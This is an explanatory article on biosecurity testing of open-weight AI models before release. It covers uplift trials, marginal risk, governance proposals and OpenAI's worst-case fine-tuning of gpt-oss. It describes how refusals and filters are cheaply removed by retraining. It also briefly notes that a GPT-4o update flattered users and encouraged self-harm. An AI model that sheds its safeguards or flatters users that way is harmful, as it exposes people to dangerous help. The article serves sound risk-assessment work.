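# Pre-release biosecurity testing of open-weight AI models: proposals, practice and barriers to compliance

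## Open weights, biological misuse and tests before release

A pre-release biosecurity test assesses how much an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, while the developer can still withhold it. The timing matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers and officials have proposed several schemes for testing these models, and developers' practice varies widely.

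An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights private. Users of these closed models send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places these arrangements on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Fully open models also have public training data and code, and a licence that sets no limits on use. Meta's Llama models have public weights but a restrictive licence and no public training code, so they usually don't meet the definition of "open source". The difference matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and change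 the model.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block some answers, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Hosting sites can delete the file, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and on private disks. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

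Some developers publish a filter along with the weights, a separate program that checks requests and answers. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as trivial to disable, but still useful to honest companies that build products on the model, and against unsophisticated abusers. Refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so users cannot simply switch them off, but AISI judges that people can remove these quickly and cheaply too. People can also retrain a model to add dangerous skills as well as remove refusals, which is called malicious fine-tuning.

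Many people want open weights because of these same freedoms. Few universities or small companies could pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. With published weights, they can adapt an existing model to a minority language or to medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed, and some of AISI's safety research depends on access to weights. Thieves could still copy closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

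### Language models and biological models

General language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from text and answer in text. They can explain a method, help to plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. The main worry is therefore that a person with a harmful aim and little laboratory training might use a model in place of an expert adviser. Commercial companies build nearly all the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have become the most prominent suppliers of open-weight models. Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released some.

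Biological models are trained mainly on protein or DNA sequences and predict what a sequence does or propose a new one. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. No published study reports a new human pathogen that was designed with AI and tested in a laboratory. Users of a biological model must know what to ask for, how to judge the result and how to make it, so the concern with these models is that they might improve the designs of experts.

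The makers of biological models are a more scattered group: university laboratories, non-profit institutes, start-ups and a few large companies. The University of Washington produced the protein designer RFdiffusion, the non-profit Arc Institute led the work on Evo 2, and Google DeepMind built AlphaProteo, which it shares only with selected researchers. A 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and rated 13 of them (23%) as having high potential for misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open source, so the often-quoted figure of 61.5% comes from a small sample.

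The two classes are becoming harder to separate because language models can act as agents, which work through a task in steps and operate other software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that such agents can manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. How much this adds to the risk is unclear, and experts still disagree over whether AI mainly helps trained people work faster or lets untrained people start.

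### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question benchmark. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of specialised questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. When it was published in 2025, the best model tested scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. Evaluators can run a benchmark on every new model and compare the scores, but a high score does not prove that a model could guide a person through a whole experiment.

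In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely, follow up on its answers and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can find dangers that the writers of a fixed test did not foresee. The results depend on who the specialists are and how long they spend, so exercises are hard to compare. In an early exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, attack plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one.

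ABC-Bench is one set of tasks that tests whether AI agents can do work such as designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. Every agent that the benchmark's developers tried beat the median human expert. In three follow-up experiments, a liquid-handling robot ran a model's scripts and assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task and measure the difference in results, called the uplift. Law and weapons treaties rule out the real task, so researchers substitute harmless ones that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a working laboratory. For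 eight weeks, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. People with models got further through the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical one about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

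Results differ for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and programming tasks in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

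The two trials measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Participants' answers on a screen improved greatly, but their laboratory work improved little or not at all. However, both trials used models from 2025, and the laboratory trial had so few successes that it could have missed a moderate effect. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the danger because novices' lack of hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. These trials take months and cost far more than an exam, so developers facing a release date will usually rely on benchmarks.

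These methods suit models that answer in words. Biological models output sequences or scores, so evaluators need other tests for them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that no comparable framework existed when its work began.

### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a refusal test measures how often it declines dangerous requests. Both may use similar questions, and a careless evaluator can confuse them. For example, when Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one of their virology benchmarks, they scored refusals as zero, so a low score could mean that a model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

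Careful evaluators test what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined it with OpenAI's biological content filter off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's question benchmarks, while its results on agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes SecureBio's separate test for refusals. The test includes questions that a model should decline and others that it should answer, since a model that refuses everything is useless to biologists. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous questions refused ranged from under 10% to almost all.

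A closed model's refusal rate is some evidence of the risk to the public, because the public uses the model with its safeguards in place. It is imperfect evidence, since 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Once the weights are public, the refusal rate applies only to the version the developer published, and an attacker can instead use an altered version that lacks the safeguards but keeps the underlying capability. Refusal tests still have some value, because many people will use the published version and few have the skill or the wish to alter it.

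The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran both kinds of test on a leading Chinese open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI also said that anyone who hosts the model can bypass its safeguards, even if they resist clever prompts. For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the closed models' external filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. These were therefore not worst-case tests, in which evaluators first remove the refusals or train the model further to make it as dangerous as they can. AISI calls that step crucial for open-weight releases, because ordinary questioning cannot show what a modified copy would do.

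*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluation methods were designed for closed models. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models also leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other sources make possible. Releasing even a capable model adds little risk if the help it gives is already available elsewhere.

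Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt the same harmful project each year. Ten would succeed using only books and the internet, and 15 would succeed if they also had the open-weight models already in circulation. If a developer released a better model, 16 would succeed. The marginal risk of that release is one extra success a year. A study that compared the new model with the internet alone would report six, because it would attribute to the new release five successes that earlier releases had already made possible.

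Both uplift trials above used the internet alone as the baseline, so they show what language models add as a group but cannot show what one more model would add.

The concept can miss risk that builds up over several releases. In the same example, if ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds one success a year, every release satisfies a rule that allows one, yet the yearly total rises from 15 to 25. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. The choice of baseline also matters. A closed model might be as capable as the new open one, but if its filters stop most attackers, the open release still adds the successes that the filters had prevented.

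*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used marginal risk to examine earlier claims about open models. It assessed each study's account of existing risks and defences, its evidence of added risk, and its assumptions. It faulted a 2023 biosecurity paper by Gopal and colleagues for not comparing the model with what was already available on the internet, and for not estimating how well controls on buying materials would work. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but it left open whether the risk was real.

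### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, tests on today's closed models give a rough preview of what anyone will soon be able to download. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months. *Open-weight models*, the group's running list of findings, includes a separate, newer figure for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

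| Who measured | Subject | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures measures biology, and AISI states that its own figure cannot be used to draw conclusions about other subjects. The gap in CAISI's scores varied widely by subject. On a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, they scored 91.4 and 95.5, though both scores were so near the maximum that the exam could hardly distinguish the models. The lag matters less for biological models, because most of them are already open-weight.

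## Proposals for testing before release and the case against them

An early proposal for compulsory tests covered biological models because most of them are open-weight from the start. Later proposals deal mainly with general language models. The proposals differ on who should run the tests, which models need them and what a developer must do after a bad result.

### Compulsory tests for biological models

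In August 2024 Doni Bloomfield and colleagues published "AI and biosecurity: The need for governance" in *Science*. They welcomed developers' voluntary promises to test biological models but argued that these were not enough on their own. They wanted national governments to pass laws requiring tests before release and preventing advanced biological models from contributing substantially to epidemics or pandemics. They worried that these models' skills are general, so a model that can design a harmless virus to carry gene therapy might also help someone design a dangerous one.

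The rules would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive biological data. Regulators can measure computing power easily, but it is a crude guide to danger, because a small model trained on sensitive data could be riskier than a large one trained on harmless sequences. The data criterion would cover that small model, but someone would have to decide which data are sensitive.

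The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of Bloomfield's co-authors worked, also advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, recommending that tests focus on pandemic-scale harms. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, researchers from the center and RAND counted the tests OpenAI was running with Los Alamos scientists among only a handful of such efforts and called for much more.

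Governments with limited money must also choose which class of model to test first, and expert reports offer conflicting guidance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two of these reports. The US National Academies studied biological design tools and found that they could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND studied language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level in biology. Both organizations concluded that an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but the National Academies' findings make continued monitoring look sufficient, while RAND's support early action.

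### Voluntary guidance for general models

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), leaves testing to developers. It covers general-purpose models, open or closed, that could help someone cause serious harm. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second, with added material on chemical and biological misuse, in January 2025. A developer that follows the guidance predicts how people might misuse a planned model, decides how much risk is acceptable, measures the risk, and releases the model only when it judges that the risk is under control.

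The second draft gave more weight to marginal risk, which favours many open-weight releases because a model with worrying skills may add little risk if other models already have them. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by the risk it adds relative to closed models and other technologies.

### Tiered release

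Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want the openness of highly capable general-purpose models to depend on how safe their developers can show them to be. Government safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from biosecurity specialists and, where secret information matters, from security agencies. Developers would assess each model against those standards before release. Özcan and colleagues recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments linking a precise safety claim to the evidence for it.

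A developer would then choose among several outcomes:

- It publishes the weights. The authors expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials may download it. Some biomedical databases, such as UK Biobank, already work in this way.
- Researchers use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without ever holding the weights.
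- If no form of access is safe enough, the developer does not release the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes further options between closed and open release. A developer can begin with a small group of testers and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the server's part of a large model. Another method would let people hold an encrypted model that only works with the developer's help, but current versions can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has.

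The case for common thresholds is that developers now apply very different ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that in the same month of 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible CBRN risk and DeepSeek released an update of its open-weight R1 with few restrictions, although R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. This shows how much the companies' practices differed, but it doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks reveal little about skill in biology.

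The scheme gives no numerical thresholds and specifies no biological test, though this is the guidance a developer would most need. Two safety institutes could therefore both adopt it and reach opposite decisions. Verified access is also risky, because a single approved researcher could turn a restricted release into an open one by leaking the file.

### Tests designed for open weights

In RAND's May 2026 proposal, Paskov and colleagues set out four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, for risks specific to open weights, because most current testing methods suit closed models. They also judged recent releases against the four approaches and found that only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all of them.

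Stephen Casper, one of the four authors, also led the paper on open technical problems. Like AISI, Casper and colleagues want evaluators to test modified versions of a model as well as the original. They add that testing only the original rewards developers for superficial safeguards, which raise test scores but disappear after a little retraining.

Nobody has settled how to run such tests. Most research covers fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in many other ways, and a defence that survives one kind of change may fail against another. Results also depend on the training data and settings that the evaluator chooses. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, computing power or the amount of text used, so their findings are hard to compare. Testing every combination would cost too much, so a standard has to specify a limited set of modifications,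 and an attacker may find one outside that set.

Even a well-designed test may not justify its burden. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, concerns how much testing a regulator can legally justify. Irregular, a company whose chief executive is a co-author, summarizes it in *Science Policy Forum Paper*. According to that summary, regulators would apply a three-step framework before requiring an evaluation. They would ask whether the test suits its purpose and weigh what it demands of the developer, including computing power, staff effort and disruption to a release. A weak benchmark could fail even if it demanded little of the developer, because it would provide little useful evidence.

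### Stating which attacker a test models

Whether a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is, because a student working alone for a weekend needs different help from a funded team of biologists. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes that are each divided into four or five tiers.

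| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses a model through an existing interface | Develops new AI capabilities |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has no relevant knowledge | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
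| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Evaluators choose a tier for each attribute separately. A small extremist cell, for example, might have little money and no laboratory but considerable knowledge and plenty of time. The resulting profile guides the design of the test. If the attacker is able to keep trying, an evaluator might count a task as solved when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, rather than once in five.

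Zhang compares this to a medical trial, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. The commitment makes it harder to choose an attacker that suits the results, and it lets outsiders see when two companies have measured different things. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve leading developers as of April 2026 and found that their descriptions of attackers varied widely. Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not a subject expert, and Anthropic's to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Others, including Cohere and Nvidia, describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions.

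A profile also makes a reassuring result more precise. Zhang cites testimony by David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. A trial can still support a narrower claim, such as that a model gave novices no measurable help over eight weeks. But developers of open-weight models cannot choose who downloads them, and a good result for novices leaves the risk from experts unknown, so a developer would need to test several profiles. Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable and when a developer should withhold a model.

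### One release under two schemes

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company wants to publish a new language model. Evaluators train a worst-case version and give it a test of laboratory troubleshooting, marked out of 100. Safety institutes have set a threshold of 40 under the tiered scheme. A second company follows NIST's draft and bases its decision mainly on marginal risk.

| Case | New model | Best open-weight model already public | Tiered scheme | Marginal risk |
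|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 45 | Restricted access or no release | Release |
| B | 38 | 20 | Release | Delay or restrict |

In case A, the tiered scheme stops a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. Özcan and colleagues do not ask developers to withdraw existing models, so the one that scored 45 stays in circulation. Researchers lose a slightly better model for little gain in public protection. The marginal rule avoids this, but it would also allow a model that scored 47 next month and another that scored 48 the month after.

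In case B, the score makes a large jump from 20 to 38, which triggers the marginal rule but stays below the threshold of 40. The jump is harmless if a model scoring below 40 is no use to an attacker, but if the institutes guessed at 40, the jump is a warning and the marginal rule is right to flag it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's pre-release study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, assessed both absolute and marginal risk, and compared the model with open-weight and closed models. A developer that assesses both kinds of risk must still decide what to do when the results conflict.

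The decision can also depend on which attacker the evaluator assumes. Suppose the model in case A scores 30 when a novice questions it for a day, and 46 only after a specialist has retrained it. An evaluator who assumes a novice attacker would pass it under the tiered scheme. The schemes also differ in scope. Bloomfield's rules would require a test if a university trained a small biological model on sensitive virus data, but *Beyond the Binary* would not clearly cover that model, because its tiers are for highly capable general-purpose models.

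### Removable safeguards

Some critics ask why developers should test open-weight models if anyone can remove the safeguards. They are right that safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. They add that even when a model resists thousands of steps of retraining, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

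The fact that refusals can be removed from an open-weight model is a good argument against relying on refusal tests, but it makes capability tests more important, because they can measure what the model can do without refusals. A model that is no use to an attacker even without its safeguards can be released. If the version without safeguards is dangerous, the developer can still withhold the model. The objection therefore succeeds only against a scheme in which the developer responds to a bad result by adding more refusals and releasing the model anyway.

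The same reasoning counts against exempting open-weight models from government review. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the US government's voluntary programme for apparently exempting them. The exemption seems to cover the Chinese models that many American companies use, as well as American models from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. If it stands, the programme will leave out the models for which a check before release matters most.

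A developer who gets a bad result can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. However, a filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if a user supplies a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer. Because filtering has to happen early, a developer who discovers a problem at the end of training may have to start again.

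The critics' better argument is that, after release, people may find ways to make the model more capable than any version the evaluators tried. Casper and colleagues note that relatively simple changes have sometimes raised a model's performance well above its advertised level. A pass is therefore a judgement based on the methods known at the time. The developer can repeat the test a year later but cannot recall the weights if the model fails.

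### Comparable models already in public use

The second common objection is that testing achieves little when similar models are already available. Withholding a model that is weaker than five others on the same download site would hardly inconvenience an attacker, and the consensus on marginal risk supports publishing it.

But the company needs a test to know that the other models are comparable. General benchmarks are not enough, because a model may be ordinary at most subjects and unusually good at biology. The comparison also has to assume the same attacker for every model. Zhang argues that without a shared attacker, each developer measures marginal risk from a different starting point. A company could then report almost no marginal risk by assuming that a novice uses its own model and an expert uses the older one.

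The objection that attackers already have the same capabilities is much weaker for the leading open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the second model Raschka highlighted, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These are general scores, but if biology follows a similar pattern, dangerous skills would exist only in closed models, where safeguards still apply, for about three months. The first open-weight model to reach that level would end this period, so its developer could not truthfully make the objection.

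A rule could therefore require the most thorough tests only for models that might be the most capable open-weight models in biology, and a short comparison for the rest. The company would need to run a cheap capability test on every model to determine which tests the rule required.

### Developers in other countries

Many American critics of restrictions worry about China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) says Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules that penalise open weights would favour closed systems and cede leadership to other countries. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a similar case and puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models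 at about a fifth of the price. CAISI assessed the same model less favourably, estimating a six-month lag.

Withholding an American model achieves little if a foreign developer will soon publish an equally capable one, but the benefit grows with the delay. In the invented example from the discussion of marginal risk, a new release led to one extra successful attack a year. Withholding that model would prevent a quarter of an attack on average if a foreign equivalent appeared three months later, and two attacks if it appeared two years later. Health agencies could also use the delay to improve their defences, and Özcan and colleagues want governments to tighten controls on laboratory equipment and materials in any case.

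This objection applies to withholding models and gives a developer no reason to skip the test. If the result is good, the company can publish with little delay and compete as before. If it is bad, the government at least learns what foreign models of similar strength may soon be able to do. However, the American company bears a burden that its foreign rival avoids, and a bad result may force it to give up a market without making anyone much safer.

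Özcan and colleagues answer that countries should agree on common standards through their safety institutes, because anyone can download a model anywhere, but their own account shows that this would be hard. The institutes have different priorities, and Singapore's is more interested in particular applications than in the most advanced models. The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain were not among them, and the summit produced no common approach to the safety of advanced AI. Until such standards exist, a government can test a foreign model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but cannot stop people from downloading it.

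### Research and competition

The benefits of open weights are another reason to be wary of restrictions. In a public letter of August 2026, Microsoft (2026) argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because thieves can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. Open weights let many more researchers look for faults and develop protections.

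Outside scrutiny does find problems, but a developer can't recall a faulty model once its weights are public. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for the open-weight gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. For a fault that could contribute to a pandemic, the scrutiny needs to come before the weights are public. A developer can give selected outside researchers early access, which preserves part of the benefit that Microsoft describes.

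Restricted access still excludes people. A researcher at a well-known university can easily prove their credentials, while a small company or an independent programmer may not qualify. Sandboxes can protect users' private data but give no direct access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that maintaining these arrangements costs money, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then have no access to them. They reply in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article for the news site Transformer, that a single serious misuse could end openness altogether. This is a political prediction, but it gives supporters of open weights their own reason to want tests.

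Most of these drawbacks come from restricting a model after a bad result. Testing itself is a smaller burden, which falls hardest on small developers. A scheme that exempts clearly weak models and restricts only those that fail would leave most research untouched. Critics can reasonably doubt that regulators would keep it so narrow, especially since no proposal has yet set a threshold that experts agree on.

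Even if a model fails a test, it may not be worth campaigning hard against its release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt expected open-weight releases at that level to cause many deaths on average, but also to reduce larger risks, such as people losing control of AI systems. On balance, Greenblatt advised against campaigning hard to stop these releases, but expected that advice to change for much more capable models.

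The conclusion depends on comparing two very uncertain quantities. Someone who doubts that open weights do much to prevent a loss of control, or who is more concerned about the nearer and better-understood danger, could accept the rest of the argument and still oppose the release. Both sides would need to know how much the model helps an attacker, and only a capability test can provide evidence of that before the weights are public.

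## Worst-case experiments on language models

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained private copies of the model to be as harmful as they could make them. OpenAI wanted to know what a determined attacker could do with an altered version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the published version refused dangerous requests.

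### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The researchers assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, access to specialised biological data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker itself, applying its best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

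OpenAI made two altered versions of the model and kept both private. One complied with nearly every dangerous request and kept its general abilities. The other also had extra training in biology and web searching, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so it used a version of o3 without refusals as a baseline for gpt-oss. It also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

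The main biology tests appear in the study and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In two of them, the model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. Another covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work.

| Test | Expert score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Published gpt-oss refused and scored about 0; the biology-trained version beat the experts |
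| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | All models beat the lower figure and none beat the higher |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published protocols | 42% (median) and 54% (consensus) | All models scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored lower |

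A refusal test would have made gpt-oss look harmless on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and web browsing. An attacker might therefore get much of this improvement without OpenAI's budget or specialised data.

In OpenAI's own tests, the biology-trained version scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but it clearly led only on TroubleshootingBench. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA.

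OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Whether the results justified the release

OpenAI based its case partly on absolute risk, arguing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was itself below High. That argument depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, which outsiders cannot check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a non-disclosure agreement. It pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert score on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA. Rating o3 below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on that single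 test, which covers faulty protocols.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first said it made a holistic judgement, and later said it had internal thresholds fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. A model weaker than o3 can still be very capable. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

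The altered gpt-oss performed below o3 overall, but the gap also varied with the test. On four question sets from SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included agent tasks and manual red-teaming, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. These results are compatible, since a model may answer exam questions well and still handle long tasks badly.

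No one can be sure that OpenAI found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that a more elaborate agent set-up might have performed better. Someone could also train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers did try asking the model each question many times and taking its most common answer, but this did not improve the results.

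METR's review improved the experiment. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models, reran the test, and added training data that resembled it more closely. It adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of the six most urgent ones implemented. However, OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. The review also did not cover the possibility of a biology company retraining gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and publishing the result.

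The evidence on marginal risk was stronger. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and browsing but did not do the same for the other open-weight models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which was still small.

That conclusion depended heavily on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and on SecureBio's questions the altered version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Partway through the testing, Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI found had caught up with the altered gpt-oss on biosecurity tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before these models came out, the same model would have been a larger advance over existing open-weight models. The rival releases lowered its marginal risk without making the public safer.

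Wallace and colleagues recognise that risk can build up in this way over a series of releases, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their experiment provided good evidence that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025, but weaker evidence that a model of that strength was safe.

### Stronger open-weight models since 2025

Open-weight models have improved considerably since then. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% without tools on GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions. CAISI later reported that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on similar questions.

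In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having reached the company's High threshold in biology, as a precaution. If open-weight models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months in biology, as they have in other subjects, they would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about February 2026. This is only an estimate, but the developer of a leading open-weight model can no longer assume that its model is weaker than a closed one that OpenAI considers below High.

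A developer repeating OpenAI's study today could therefore more easily show that its model's marginal risk was small, because it would compare the model with much stronger open-weight rivals. The other part of OpenAI's argument, that the model was safe in absolute terms, would be harder to support.

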